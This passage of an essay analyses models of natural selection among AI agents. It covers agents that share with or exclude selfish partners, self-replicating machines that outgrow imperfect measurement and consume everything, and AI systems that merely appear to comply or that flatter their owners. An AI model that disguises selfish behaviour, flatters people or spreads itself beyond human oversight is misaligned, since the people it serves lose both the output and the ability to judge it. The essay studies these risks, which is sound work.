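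A designer could therefore keep the principles in a separate file that the agent cannot edit. Chassang combined principles and memory because he wanted legitimate business concerns to compete with the long-term goal, as they do in companies. A locked file would probably have prevented much of the drift in his simulations. It wouldn't stop a competing firm from releasing selfish agents, though, so agents with locked principles would still need a way to exclude them.

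### When a partner's principles are hard to check

Enforcement requires agents to know each other's principles, which Chassang identifies as the main one of his strong assumptions. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, but a trading partner would also have to know that the constitution governs every important decision, and checking this might expose trade secrets. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told an audience that he would not say Claude follows its constitution "100 percent of the time".

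Enforcement can still work when enforcers sometimes mistake completely selfish agents for sharers. If enforcers give away half their beer, a rare selfish newcomer outgrows them only if more than half of them mistake it for a sharer. Slightly less generous agents are harder to stop. Chassang's enforcers gave 50% but accepted partners that gave 40%. An agent that gave 40% would pass the check and invest 60% of its beer instead of 50%, so it would grow 20% faster. In the simplified version, such agents would go from 1% of the population to a majority in 26 rounds. His theorems don't cover them because every agent in the theorems shares either a fixed amount or nothing.

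*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how much damage such small differences can do. In its model, humans remain in charge. Firms buy machines at market prices and decide how much electricity to give them. Each machine uses the first part of its output to make copies of itself and the rest to make goods for people. In the efficient economy, every machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself.

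If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, this economy can be stable. The market can set a price of zero for machines that make too many copies, so firms have no reason to give them the electricity to do it. If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines cost the same, and the ones that make more copies take over.

In the intermediate case, buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many copies a machine's producer made. Suppose the measurement is off by at most 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. A machine that makes 1.1 copies produces a suspiciously high reading 50% of the time. If buyers scrap all its copies each time, 0.55 copies survive on average, and the type dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies has a tenth of the excess but produces a suspicious reading only 0.5% of the time. On average 1.005 of its copies survive, so the type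 spreads.

Ely and Szentes prove that with any imperfection of this kind, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. The proof relies on errors near the limit being extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time, only about 0.96 copies would survive, and the efficient economy could be stable. So the theorem doesn't cover every kind of imperfect measurement, but it shows that even highly accurate measurement may be useless against small deviations.

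Prices constrain the machines in one paper, and trading partners constrain the agents in the other. But Chassang's readable constitutions amount to perfect transparency, the only case in which Ely and Szentes also found that a good outcome can last. Neither paper gives a designer much reason for confidence if agents can only estimate each other's principles.

### Who decides which agents spread

An agent succeeds in the farming game by acquiring farms, whereas most AI systems today spread because people choose to use them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, warned about natural selection among AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* replies that people do the selecting and, being intelligent and foresighted, can favour traits such as obedience, as breeders did with domestic animals. It argues that even ruthless market competition need not favour selfish machines, but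 agrees that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that people select AI for its usefulness, so AI is more likely to flatter people than to want to dominate them.

This is a good objection to treating the farming game as a description of the present. If the care robots in a retirement village neglected the residents, families would buy different ones, but only if they noticed. A robot that flattered its owner might also sell better than one that reported bad news. In Ely and Szentes's model, humans also choose the machines, and they lose everything because they can't see exactly what they are choosing.

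Principles can also spread when no one copies an agent. Chassang compares his model with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which ideas passed from agent to agent although the agents apparently did not copy themselves.

He also assumes the worst case, in which humans have no control left. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study a world in which AI systems still need people to restore them after failures. Copies of one model share software and hardware, so a single fault can disable many at once. If people preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, then a system that helps people improves its own chance of being restored after a failure.

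Suppose selfish systems double in number each round and helpful ones multiply by 1.8. Every tenth round, neither kind grows and both suffer a failure. Only 1% of the selfish systems survive it, compared with 50% of the helpful ones, because people mainly restore those. Over ten rounds the selfish population grows about fivefold and the helpful one about 99-fold. The selfish population would instead grow 256-fold if people could not tell the two kinds apart and restored half of each, or if selfish systems learned to restore half of their own population.

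Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no helpfulness at all if people target their help too inaccurately, or if AI systems can restore themselves too well. People may also stop trying to identify helpful systems, because this takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. If evaluation is imperfect, using strict penalties instead can favour systems that only appear to comply. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline.

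Still, people in this model have something to offer in return, unlike people in the farming game, where only other agents can make sharing worthwhile. For that to work, the agents must need each other. A selfish company that grew both crops and brewed its own beer could ignore every refusal, and Chassang accepts that his approach cannot work if production becomes highly concentrated. He adds that many separate agents could still discipline each other even if most of them used language models from a few providers.

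### Principles that bend under pressure

One objection to pragmatic enforcement is that a principle is weak if agents suspend it when following it hurts them. Chassang replies that relaxing such a principle in bad times may preserve the commitment better than strict compliance that eliminates everyone who holds it. He sees the same problem in companies with environmental goals and in governments that uphold the rule of law among others that don't.

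His reply is convincing as long as the principle does return. When unconditional enforcers make up 10% of the population, they invest an eighteenth as much as their selfish neighbours, so soon none would be left to share anything. Pragmatic agents keep pace with the selfish ones and can start sharing again later. But people may have to wait a long time, because with the thresholds in the example they receive no beer from pragmatic agents until these make up 85% of the population. Below 50%, pragmatic agents behave exactly like selfish ones, so nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they still held the principle.

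A dormant principle can also disappear. While pragmatic agents are a minority, those that lose their sharing rule do as well as those that keep it, so selection doesn't preserve the rule. At the simulations' rate of rewriting, just over half of the farm lines would lose the rule within 28 rounds. The simulated constitution may have done better partly because it always required some sharing, which gave agents a reason to keep the rule in their limited memory.

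The conditions for suspending a principle also matter. In the simulations, the software told agents the true average share of beer that humans received. An agent that had to estimate this itself could easily find a reason to conclude that times were bad, especially if its growth depended on that conclusion.

Pragmatism suits some principles better than others. Care robots that spent less time with residents during a difficult month could make up for it later, but they could not undo sharing what residents had told them in confidence.
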